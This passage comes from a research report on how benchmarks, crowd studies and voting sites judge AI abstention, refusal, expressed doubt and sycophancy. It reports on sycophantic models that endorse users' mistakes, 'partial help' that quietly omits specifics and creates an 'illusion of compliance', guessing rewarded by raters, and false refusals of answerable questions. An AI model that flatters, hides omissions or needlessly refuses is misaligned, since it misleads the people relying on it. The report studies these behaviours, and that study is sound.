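These figures don't show whether the newer model was withholding good answers. Kalai and colleagues provide some evidence, because they reran the comparison and also told the models to make their best guess. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. When told to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, so guessing added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions. Like system B in the earlier example, it had few right answers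 to withhold. When told to guess, it also slightly outscored o4-mini, which got 20.2% right, so o4-mini's lead in accuracy under the ordinary instructions came from guessing more often.

### Benchmarks that count abstentions

*AbstentionBench* uses 20 datasets to test how models handle unanswerable questions, such as those that rest on false premises, leave out necessary information or ask about things nobody knows. In its 2025 tests of 20 models, larger models did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. A system that declined every question would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones, so buyers also need to see how a model handles answerable questions.

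AA-Omniscience instead uses questions with known answers and lets models decline to answer rather than guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to an error penalty of 1. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers gets 0. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original set with version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy or were already public and corrected ambiguous ones.

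Scores have risen quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above 0. A year later, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Much of this progress comes from answering more questions correctly. The highest accuracy rose from 57% in April 2026 to 68% at the start of November, although a change of version makes the figures only roughly comparable. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead in accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

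Two models can reach nearly the same net score with different error rates. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 and Gemini 4 Argon 42 on the older version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and Argon 50%. Of the questions each model didn't get right, Astra answered 51% incorrectly and Argon 15%. That is about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions for Astra and 7 or 8 for Argon.

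The near tie therefore results from setting the penalty at 1. With no penalty, Astra leads by 13 points. With a penalty of 3, Astra would score about 6 and Argon about 27. A company that uses AI to suggest quiz ideas should prefer Astra, and one that uses it to look up safety limits should prefer Argon, yet the published net scores make the two look interchangeable.

Argon's developer also accepted lower accuracy. Argon's accuracy was 5 percentage points below that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but Artificial Analysis attributes Argon's much higher overall ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. Developers do not always base releases on accuracy scores, and a ranking that counts errors can reward caution.

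### What a low error rate can hide

A low error rate can also be misleading. In August 2026, the model with the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, at 1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so MiniCPM5-1B's rate doesn't show how many questions it answered correctly.

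*HalluLens*, a benchmark that Bang, Ji and colleagues published in 2025, guards against this by also reporting how often models decline questions that have an answer. On one of its tasks, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested, but it declined 56.77% of the answerable questions. *HalluLens* counts these as false refusals, but some may have been sensible, since a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. Backus and Little's difficulty check has the same limit.

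These measures also cannot separate systems A and B in the earlier example. Both would have a net score of 56 and a hallucination rate of 5%, although A withheld 22 right answers and B only 2. System C, which recklessly answered every question, would have a hallucination rate of 100% and a net score of 50, so the net score does at least rank it last.

Many buyers will see only a composite ranking, such as the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. The index averages nine benchmarks, and since October 2026 accuracy on AA-Omniscience has counted for 10% of the score and avoiding hallucination for 5%. A and B would each earn 10.6 of a possible 15 points on these two components combined, and C would earn 7.5. This part of the index therefore favours restraint, although C is the most accurate of the three.

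Combining the two measures in this way can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and declines 5. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because half of its 10 failures are wrong answers. If it answered one of the declined questions correctly, 5 of its 9 failures would be wrong answers, so the rate would rise to 56% and its combined score would fall from 11.5 to 11.3. No leading model had reached 90% accuracy by November 2026, but the example shows why buyers should look at the counts of right, wrong and declined answers as well as the ratios.

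### Agents that could ask for help

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, have more ways to hold back. An agent can ask what an unclear instruction means or hand the task to a person. Either may be better than sending a wrong payment or changing the wrong file.

The main scoring rules for the agent benchmarks in the Intelligence Index don't mention credit for caution. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists five of these benchmarks, which cover office work, programming and scientific research and together make up 60% of the index. Two of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, run automatic tests on the finished work and record a pass or a fail. An agent that leaves the work undone because it stopped to ask a sensible question fails just like one that does the work wrongly. FrontierCode 2.0 gives zero to any change that fails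 an essential check.

AutomationBench-AA, which has agents work across simulated business software, does more to encourage caution. Artificial Analysis awards points for the objectives an agent completes, but none for a task in which it breaks a guardrail (a rule about what it must not do). An agent that continues recklessly can therefore lose the points it has already earned on a task. But an agent that stops earns nothing extra for explaining why or for handing the rest of the task to the right person.

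Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a legal benchmark outside the index, penalises made-up claims in a similar way. According to Artificial Analysis, a document that meets every requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This gives an agent a reason to leave out doubtful claims that the task doesn't require. But the agent has little to lose by guessing at a required claim, since leaving it out would fail the requirement.

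Some benchmarks do reward handing over or asking. The Decision Index, also from Artificial Analysis, tests models that choose from fixed options and give a probability for each, such as which team should handle a customer's complaint. One of its six tests, NVIDIA's When2Call, makes up 10% of the index and includes cases where the right choice is to ask the user for missing details or to say that none of the available tools can help.

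Most of the Decision Index uses a score that gives credit for deferral without setting one fixed penalty for wrong answers. If a model gives its chosen answer a probability *p*, it earns 50 × (2 − (1 − *p*)²) points when right and 50 × (1 − *p*²) when wrong. A model that is 90% sure earns 99.5 points if right and 9.5 if wrong. At 60%, it earns 92 or 32. A model that gives its answer zero probability earns 50 either way.

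Artificial Analysis explains that this score equals the payoff from answering when *p* is above a threshold and sending the question elsewhere when it is not, averaged over every possible threshold. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, it is the score with credit *t* for abstaining, averaged over all values of *t* from 0 to 1. A model does best on average by reporting its true chance of being right, rather than overstating or understating it.

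The average still hides differences that matter to particular buyers. A hospital might care only about thresholds above 95%, which make up a twentieth of the range. The score also uses an assumed value for sending a question elsewhere, not a measurement of what happens next. The person who receives the question takes time to answer it and may get it wrong.

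## Experiments on how people judge refusals and expressed doubt

People watching a demo have to interpret an abstention themselves, without the fixed scoring rule a benchmark uses. In Backus and Little's model, an expert who says "I don't know" falls in the listener's opinion. Several experiments have tested how people react to AI systems that decline or express doubt, but the participants were members of the public rather than professional buyers.

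### Right answers, false answers and refusals side by side

The most direct test is *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, along with an AI system's reply to each question. The questions were general, such as what happens if you swallow gum and whether lawyers may lie for their clients. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct two-sentence answer to each question and a believable false one.

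One group of participants saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals, and two groups saw four. Some refusals said only "I'm unable to answer that question." Others added that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the answers the system gave were false.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. At the end they rated the whole system on 13 items, including how competent and trustworthy it was and whether they intended to use it. The table's average over all replies weights each kind of reply by how often the group saw it.

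| Group | Right answers | False answers | Refusals | Average over 18 replies | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 | 3.35 |
| Two refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| Two refusals, reason given | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 | 3.32 |
| Four refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 | 3.21 |
| Four refusals, reason given | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 | 3.22 |

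Every group that saw refusals liked them least, well below false answers. People partly saw through the false answers, rating their accuracy at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for right answers. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people value a definite answer for its own sake. A simpler reason may also be that participants thought many of the false answers had a fair chance of being right, since their average rating was close to the middle of the scale. When errors have no consequences, as on a benchmark that doesn't penalize them, an answer that might be right is better than no answer.

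On these ratings, withholding answers would lower satisfaction even if every withheld answer were false. If the system in the first group had withheld four of its nine false answers and none of its right ones, its selective accuracy would have risen from 50% to 64%. But average satisfaction would have fallen from 3.38 to about 3.0, assuming participants rated each kind of reply as they did in the experiment. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train models on such ratings could teach them to guess. The same concern applies to public votes between chatbots.

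### No credit for care

Participants in this experiment did not put more trust in the answers of a system that sometimes declined, though they could have reasoned that it answered only when it was sure. They rated right answers at 3.98 for accuracy when the system never refused and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it did. Ratings of false answers were also about the same in every group, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

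Participants also estimated, from 0 to 100%, how confident the AI was in each reply. Their estimates were about 46 points lower for refusals than for answers, so they took a refusal as a sign of doubt about that question. But they didn't think a system that refused some questions was more confident in the answers it gave.

Participants had no good reason to credit the refusing systems with care. The researchers rotated the refusals across the questions, regardless of which ones a model would have got wrong, and the refusing systems' answers were no more accurate than the others'. The experiment therefore shows that people don't automatically give credit for refusals, but it doesn't show whether they would notice refusals that replaced wrong answers. They might if they saw enough replies, since they could partly tell right answers from false ones.

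Refusals had little effect on the overall ratings. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the other four (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28), so a small penalty for refusing is possible but a large one is unlikely. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judged systems that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction.

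This is a milder reaction than Backus and Little's model predicts. However, each participant saw only one system, and a buyer who puts the same ten questions to two vendors will notice if only one answers. A buyer who scores the demo question by question would probably rank the refusing system lower, while one who writes down a general impression at the end might not.

Reactions also depended on a personality trait called the need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Among people one standard deviation above average on this trait, the system that never refused scored 0.41 points higher overall than the refusing ones. Among people one standard deviation below average, it scored 0.24 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. People who wanted definite answers were also worse at telling right answers from false ones, so a confident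 but unreliable product has two advantages if such a person has the deciding vote on a purchase.

### Giving a reason, or giving part of an answer

When the system refused twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants who saw four explained refusals read each of two stock reasons twice, so the repetition may have annoyed them, or they may have lost patience with a system that kept declining. Even when the system refused only twice and explained why, its refusals scored about a point lower than false answers. Explanations had no significant effect on the system's overall rating.

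The reasons in this experiment gave very little detail and did not mention which sources conflicted or where else the participant might look. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about requests beyond the system's technical ability and one about requests that a policy forbids. Participants found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated denials that diverted them to something else.

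In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of replies on 480 people in the US. The refusals followed safety rules, so they didn't show what the system knew. Participants liked full answers best and blunt refusals least. In between, refusals with a reason did slightly better than offers of related information.

The most popular way of holding back was partial help, in which the AI gives a general answer and leaves out the specifics without telling the user. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a blunt refusal. Zheng and colleagues recommend it to keep users safe and satisfied, but also describe it as "creating an illusion of compliance".

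That illusion makes it harder for a buyer to measure restraint. The buyer can count open abstentions and run a difficulty check on them, but a vague reply looks like an answer, so the system's coverage appears complete. Davies's human experts escape scrutiny in the same way. A vendor could make a weak system both more popular and harder to evaluate by making its replies vaguer.

Zheng and colleagues used five reward models, which score replies during training, and GPT-4o to rate different ways of declining a request. The models often ranked partial help below the other ways, so training at the time did not seem to favour it.

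The study also suggests that people react worse to refusals they don't expect. How well a reply matched participants' expectations explained more of their reaction than whether they had been asked to imagine a harmless or a malicious motive. Vendors might therefore soften the reaction by telling buyers before a demo which kinds of questions the system will decline, although Zheng and colleagues did not test such warnings.

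### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

A system can also answer a question but express doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 US crowd workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All of them could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. The first group saw replies that expressed no doubt. For the second group, half of the replies began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For the third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

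| | No doubt expressed | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Final answer was right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Intention to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |

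People answered more accurately when the system expressed doubt in the first person, mainly because they accepted fewer of its errors. They were no less accurate when the system was right. But they were less willing to use it again, even though they considered it just as trustworthy as people who saw no doubt did. When the doubt was worded impersonally, people remained willing to use the system, but the gain in accuracy was smaller and not statistically significant. A vendor who cared only about demand would therefore choose the impersonal wording or express no doubt at all.

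Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people who had seen expressions of doubt why they thought the system used them. This question is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether people see caution or incapability. A majority, 102, said the system could not answer the question, for example because it found nothing or its sources conflicted. Ten said the question was hard. Three thought the system had a programmed threshold for expressing doubt, which is roughly how the confidence filters described earlier work, and a few thought it was trying to protect its credibility or avoid liability.

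So most people saw an inability, but not always incapability in this report's sense, because any system might have failed when its sources conflicted. The wording also influenced what people blamed. About 21% of those who saw first-person doubt attributed it to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal doubt.

Stronger wording can have a much larger effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI's answer 84% of the time when it opened with "I am sure it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Impersonal wording didn't prevent the drop, since reliance was also 4% with "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. Kim's participants may have reacted less because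 they saw a full answer with links to sources, not just an opening phrase.

### Why uncertain advice can still be popular

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies of human advisers, in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event and then made their own forecast. As in earlier research, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not dislike advice that contained uncertainty, such as a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was more likely than another.

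Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that when participants chose between two advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) compared advisers' forecasts with and without a confidence interval. In all but one study, participants were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it had an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

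The difference seems to lie partly in what the listener learns from the doubt. "Between 40 and 60 units, most likely 50" helps a manager decide how much stock to order. "I'm not sure, but 50" gives the same best guess and adds only that the speaker might be wrong, not by how much. A refusal gives the manager no estimate. On this account, people accept doubt that comes with usable information and penalise doubt that only lowers their opinion of the speaker. This doesn't explain an exception mentioned by Chicago Booth, in which participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident qualified the advice with "probably".

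The kind of question probably matters as well. Everyone knows that nobody can be certain about a future event, so an adviser who gives a range does not appear ignorant. The listener already knows the question is hard, which is what Backus and Little's difficulty check would establish. The questions about chewing gum and medicine had definite answers, so participants could reasonably assume that a better system would have known them. If this is right, an AI system that forecasts sales should lose little credibility by showing its uncertainty, while one that looks up clauses in a contract will look incapable when it expresses doubt. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of question directly.

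A vendor who wants to make caution acceptable could therefore replace "I can't answer that" with a more specific reply. A contracts assistant, for example, might say that two versions of the agreement give different notice periods, quote both and name the person who can say which is in force. The assistant still abstains, but its reply shows some competent work that the buyer can check. A system that had found nothing could not produce this reply as easily, although it could invent the conflict.

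### From crowd workers to buyers

Professional buyers might react differently from the people in these studies. Participants in the three AI experiments with published pay rates received a fixed payment or an hourly rate, and lost nothing if they accepted a false answer. A hospital choosing a drug-information tool has much more to lose, and may welcome a refusal that a crowd worker finds irritating. But a manager who watches the demo and will never use the tool could be more impressed by fluent answers than the staff who will have to correct them.

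The tasks were artificial too. Nahar and colleagues used pre-written answers, so participants couldn't rephrase a question or ask the system what it needed to know. Kim and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when they look up their own symptoms. Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that participants stayed in their assigned roles. A purchase also involves repeated contact, and *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), on mental health support, treats refusals as experiences that change during an interaction.

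The most important gap in these AI experiments is that a hesitant answer was as likely to be right as a confident one, because Kim and colleagues, like Nahar and colleagues, placed the doubt at random. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the wording, but it gave participants no chance to learn that a system hesitates for good reason. A better test for procurement would give people two systems with equal knowledge, one of which declines mostly when it would be wrong, and show them which answers were right. They would then choose one system to keep, and their pay would depend on both its later errors and its correct answers.

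## Experiments on flattery and disagreement

People who try out an AI system often tell it what they think. A manager testing a contracts assistant might ask whether a clause is safe and add that it looks fine. If the clause is dangerous, a sycophantic system can still please the manager by agreeing, while a candid one has to contradict the person who will decide on the purchase. Recent experiments have tested which kind of system people prefer, though mostly with personal or political questions rather than questions about work.

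### Agreement wins approval

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute described on an online forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

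The agreeing system did better on every measure of approval. On a seven-point scale, people rated the quality of its replies 0.46 to 0.90 points higher, depending on the experiment, and their willingness to use it again 0.61 to 0.96 points higher. They also trusted its integrity and capability more. Agreement therefore made the system look more capable, although the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote both kinds of reply. However, the disapproving chatbot in the third experiment had to find fault whatever the person had done, so some people may have had good reason to rate it lower.

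Each of these participants saw only one system, whereas buyers usually compare several. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 US adults discussed a personal situation in a three-turn conversation with each of three systems, labelled A, B and C. One system agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeing system, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The order in which they tried the systems made no detectable difference.

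People who chose the agreeing system mostly did so because of how the conversation felt. They were more likely than the others to say that their chosen system understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, a judge can defeat flattery by favouring the more surprising of two plausible answers, but most people in this experiment favoured the less surprising one. Still, 45% chose one of the two less agreeable systems, so it is far from certain that a buyer will prefer the agreeing one.

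A longer trial may not change this. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, with one of the three systems 12 times over three weeks. Those with the agreeing system consistently found the conversations more helpful, and felt better understood as the weeks went on. But participants had no record of right and wrong answers to learn from, whereas a pilot at work can provide one.

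### What users overlook

Cheng and colleagues found that people described the agreeing and disapproving systems as objective equally often. This suggests, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. The finding is weaker than it sounds because it comes from counting mentions of objectivity in participants' written comments. Someone could notice that a system agreed with them and think they deserved it. In the three-system experiment, people who chose the challenging system were more likely than those who chose the agreeing one to say it gave the most objective advice, so at least some people can see a difference when they try the systems side by side.

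Other research suggests that flattery is easy to miss. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. They concluded that people have a "preference for and blindness to" sycophantic AI, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

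The experiment closest to office work is *Invisible Saboteurs* by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025). They asked 24 students with little machine learning experience to repair two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken diagnoses, and the other corrected them. With the agreeing chatbot, students spent more time following unhelpful advice and did significantly worse. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 described no difference related to sycophancy when interviewers asked.

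The students did feel they had made more progress with the correcting chatbot, but several attributed differences between the chatbots to their own prompts or knowledge. One student who did worse with the agreeing chatbot blamed the quality of their own questions. A buyer might make the same mistake after a disappointing demo. The study had only 24 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference in the ratings.

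Ordinary benchmarks can miss sycophancy too. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and to keep its answer unless the user gave new evidence or a good reason to change it. The other two had instructions to be agreeable, one mildly and one strongly.

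All four versions answered general-knowledge questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They also answered questions from TruthfulQA while a simulated user kept arguing for an incorrect answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

| Version | Correct on general knowledge | Correct after repeated challenges | Users' satisfaction compared with the objective version (five-point scale) |
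|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | – |
| Default | 54% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 54% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 54% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The four versions had such similar general-knowledge scores that a buyer who looked only at those could not tell them apart. Under pressure, the objective version got 22 more questions right per 100 than the default. Yet users found it less satisfying and less respectful than every other version, and less trustworthy than the default. People's confidence in their own opinion also fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% of those with the default.

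The policy proposals had no correct answer, so these users did not knowingly prefer wrong answers, and nobody who talked to the objective version saw the benefit of its accuracy. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the system's tone as well as how often it agreed, so some users may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its independence.

### More flattery than usual

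*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether a system more flattering than today's products would be more popular, as it should be if people simply liked flattery. About 1,500 US adults each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide money between savings and shares, how much tax someone owed, or how much to give to a stranger. Many of the decisions affected participants' pay.

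Participants first said which way they were leaning. They made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot for up to four minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann designed the ordinary chatbot to resemble consumer products such as ChatGPT, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. The more sycophantic chatbot had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share to 77%.

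The extra flattery did not make the chatbot more popular. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. When asked whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation, about 65% chose the same one. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic chatbot, which is only weak evidence of a difference. The researchers acted on this choice for 1% of participants, so it could have a real effect, but nobody had to pay for it.

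These effects are tiny, but with about 10,000 conversations the experiment could have detected even a small preference for extra flattery. The 95% confidence interval for usefulness runs from 0.10 to 0.03 points lower, and the interval for choosing the same chatbot again runs from about 3 percentage points lower to roughly no difference. The underlying model mattered more: people rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points and were over 5 percentage points more likely to want it again.

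One reason may be that participants wanted help with the decision, and the more sycophantic chatbot gave less of it. When a question had a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made participants' answers more accurate. The more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often.

The ordinary chatbot also drew people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it mostly supported what each side already thought. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further apart. Extra flattery removed most of the convergence but did not reverse it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from AI and discount it. This explanation is supported by the finding that the ordinary chatbot drew opinions together more among people who used AI at least weekly. Buyers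 with experience of chatbots may therefore be harder to flatter than first-time users.

Flattery can also backfire when it is obvious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides. When its tone was neutral, people found the chatbot more authentic if it adopted their opinion (4.09 out of 7, against 3.71). When it also praised them, they found it less authentic if it adopted their opinion (3.55, against 4.03). Trust followed the same pattern. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, a model that agreed with users' factual errors lost their trust over the course of a task. A vendor would therefore do better to win over a buyer with quiet agreement, which is also harder to notice, than with lavish praise.

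### Does demand push towards flattery?

Much of the apparent conflict between these results disappears when each system is compared with ordinary products. The table shows the differences in ratings as percentages of each scale's range. The studies' questions differed, so the direction of each difference matters more than its exact size.

| Study | Topic | Less agreeable system | More agreeable system | Change in rating with more agreement |
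|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Personal conflicts | Disapproving | Agreeing | Quality: +8% |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy proposals | Objective | Default | Satisfaction: +16% |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy proposals | Default | Strongly agreeable | Satisfaction: −3%, not significant |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions | Ordinary | More sycophantic | Usefulness: −2% |

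In the first two rows, the less agreeable system was more critical than a typical chatbot. Cheng and colleagues checked that their agreeing chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, so their comparison shows that people prefer something like an ordinary product to one that tells them they are wrong. In the last two rows, researchers added flattery to an ordinary chatbot, and approval did not rise.

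The three-system experiment also fits this pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral system by removing validating language from the model's ordinary replies, so it was probably less agreeable than the products people were used to. Because the experiment included no ordinary chatbot, it cannot show whether people want more agreement than they already get.

The type of task is another possible explanation. People discussing a painful conflict may want to feel understood, while people calculating tax want the right figure. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to want AI help with decisions that were complex or had a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral decisions. But the task cannot explain everything, because extra agreement did not raise ratings in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, which had no correct answers. That study had only about 50 people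 per version, so it could have missed a small preference for agreement. None of these experiments varied both the topic and the amount of flattery across the full range from critical to fawning.

The products on sale show no sign of becoming more flattering either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and counted the arguments in each first reply. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but there was no significant trend after 2024. Testing only first replies may miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation or depends on what a product remembers about its user. It is also unclear why there was no trend. Vendors may already have found the level of flattery that users like, or they may hold back for other reasons, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

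Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, and Conlon and Schwardmann find no sign that those forces are increasing it. Both can be right, because vendors seem to have little commercial reason to make ordinary products more flattering, but a vendor may lose customers if its system contradicts users more than its rivals' systems do.

### From personal advice to workplace purchases

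Agreement is most likely to sway a buyer when the user reveals an opinion and nobody checks the answers. Many demos meet both conditions. The buyer may even have a personal stake, for example if they test a writing assistant on their own report. Naveed and Fain tested how the four versions reacted when a user said they liked a piece of work. In comparisons where one reply was more positive than the other, the default version gave the more positive reply to the user who liked the work 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the objective version.

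How much this harms the buyer depends on the work. In another of Naveed and Fain's experiments, 198 people each used one of the four versions to improve two emails, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones. An AI grader rated the final emails about equally good whichever version people had used. But in the programming experiment, agreement led students to pursue the wrong fault. A pilot limited to easy tasks could therefore make a sycophantic system look harmless.

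Like the experiments on refusals, these did not test professional buyers. A purchasing manager may care little about feeling understood by an AI payroll assistant and may expect a good adviser to object. But a senior manager who is used to staff agreeing with them may take offence if a machine disagrees with them in front of those staff.

The experiments also don't show how buyers treat abstention, because flattery and failure to abstain are different faults. A system can contradict users freely and still answer questions it should decline, or it can often say "I don't know" but echo the user's opinion when it does answer. A system that disagrees also gives the user an answer to consider, while one that abstains does not, so the poor ratings of the objective version are not evidence of how people would rate a cautious one.

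The two faults can combine when a user won't accept "I don't know" as an answer. Someone watching a demo might ask for a best guess, and a sycophantic system would give one even if the stakes made guessing unwise. In the earlier invented example, systems A and B each declined 40 questions. If the buyer pressed for answers to all 40 and both systems guessed, A would get 22 right and B only 2. An audience that could not check the answers would find both equally obliging.

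## Ratings and votes from systems in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the topics and often wrote the replies. Public voting sites and feedback buttons collect far more judgements, from people who ask their own questions. Buyers consult the resulting rankings, and developers use the judgements to train new models. But most people who vote or give feedback judge an answer soon after reading it, much as a demo audience does.

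### From votes to a ranking

The best-known voting site is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and has also been called LMArena. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024.

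Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the first should beat the second with probability

1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Arena gives each model the strength that best fits all the votes. This lets it compare models that were never paired, through opponents they share. If A beats B in three votes out of four, and B beats C equally often, A should beat C nine times in ten. The published scores put these strengths on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

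The ranking has no separate category for abstentions. If one model says "I don't know" and the other makes something up, a vote for the made-up answer counts as much as a vote for a correct one.

### What voters miss

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to fact-check and judge a sample of the same answers, spending three to five minutes on each comparison. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Ordinary voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b in 81% of comparisons, while the two fact-checking students preferred it in 87% and 89%. Ordinary voters still ranked the better model first, but they understated its lead.

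Some voters may not read both answers. *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller voting site, counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both. This and other checks left 1,291 of 1,685 votes.

Signs of reliability can also mislead voters. In *Search Arena* (2025), which compared AI systems that search the web, people favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported its claims. But voters on *SciArena* (2025), a site for questions about scientific literature, preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. People who ask such questions may know the literature better or be more inclined to check it.

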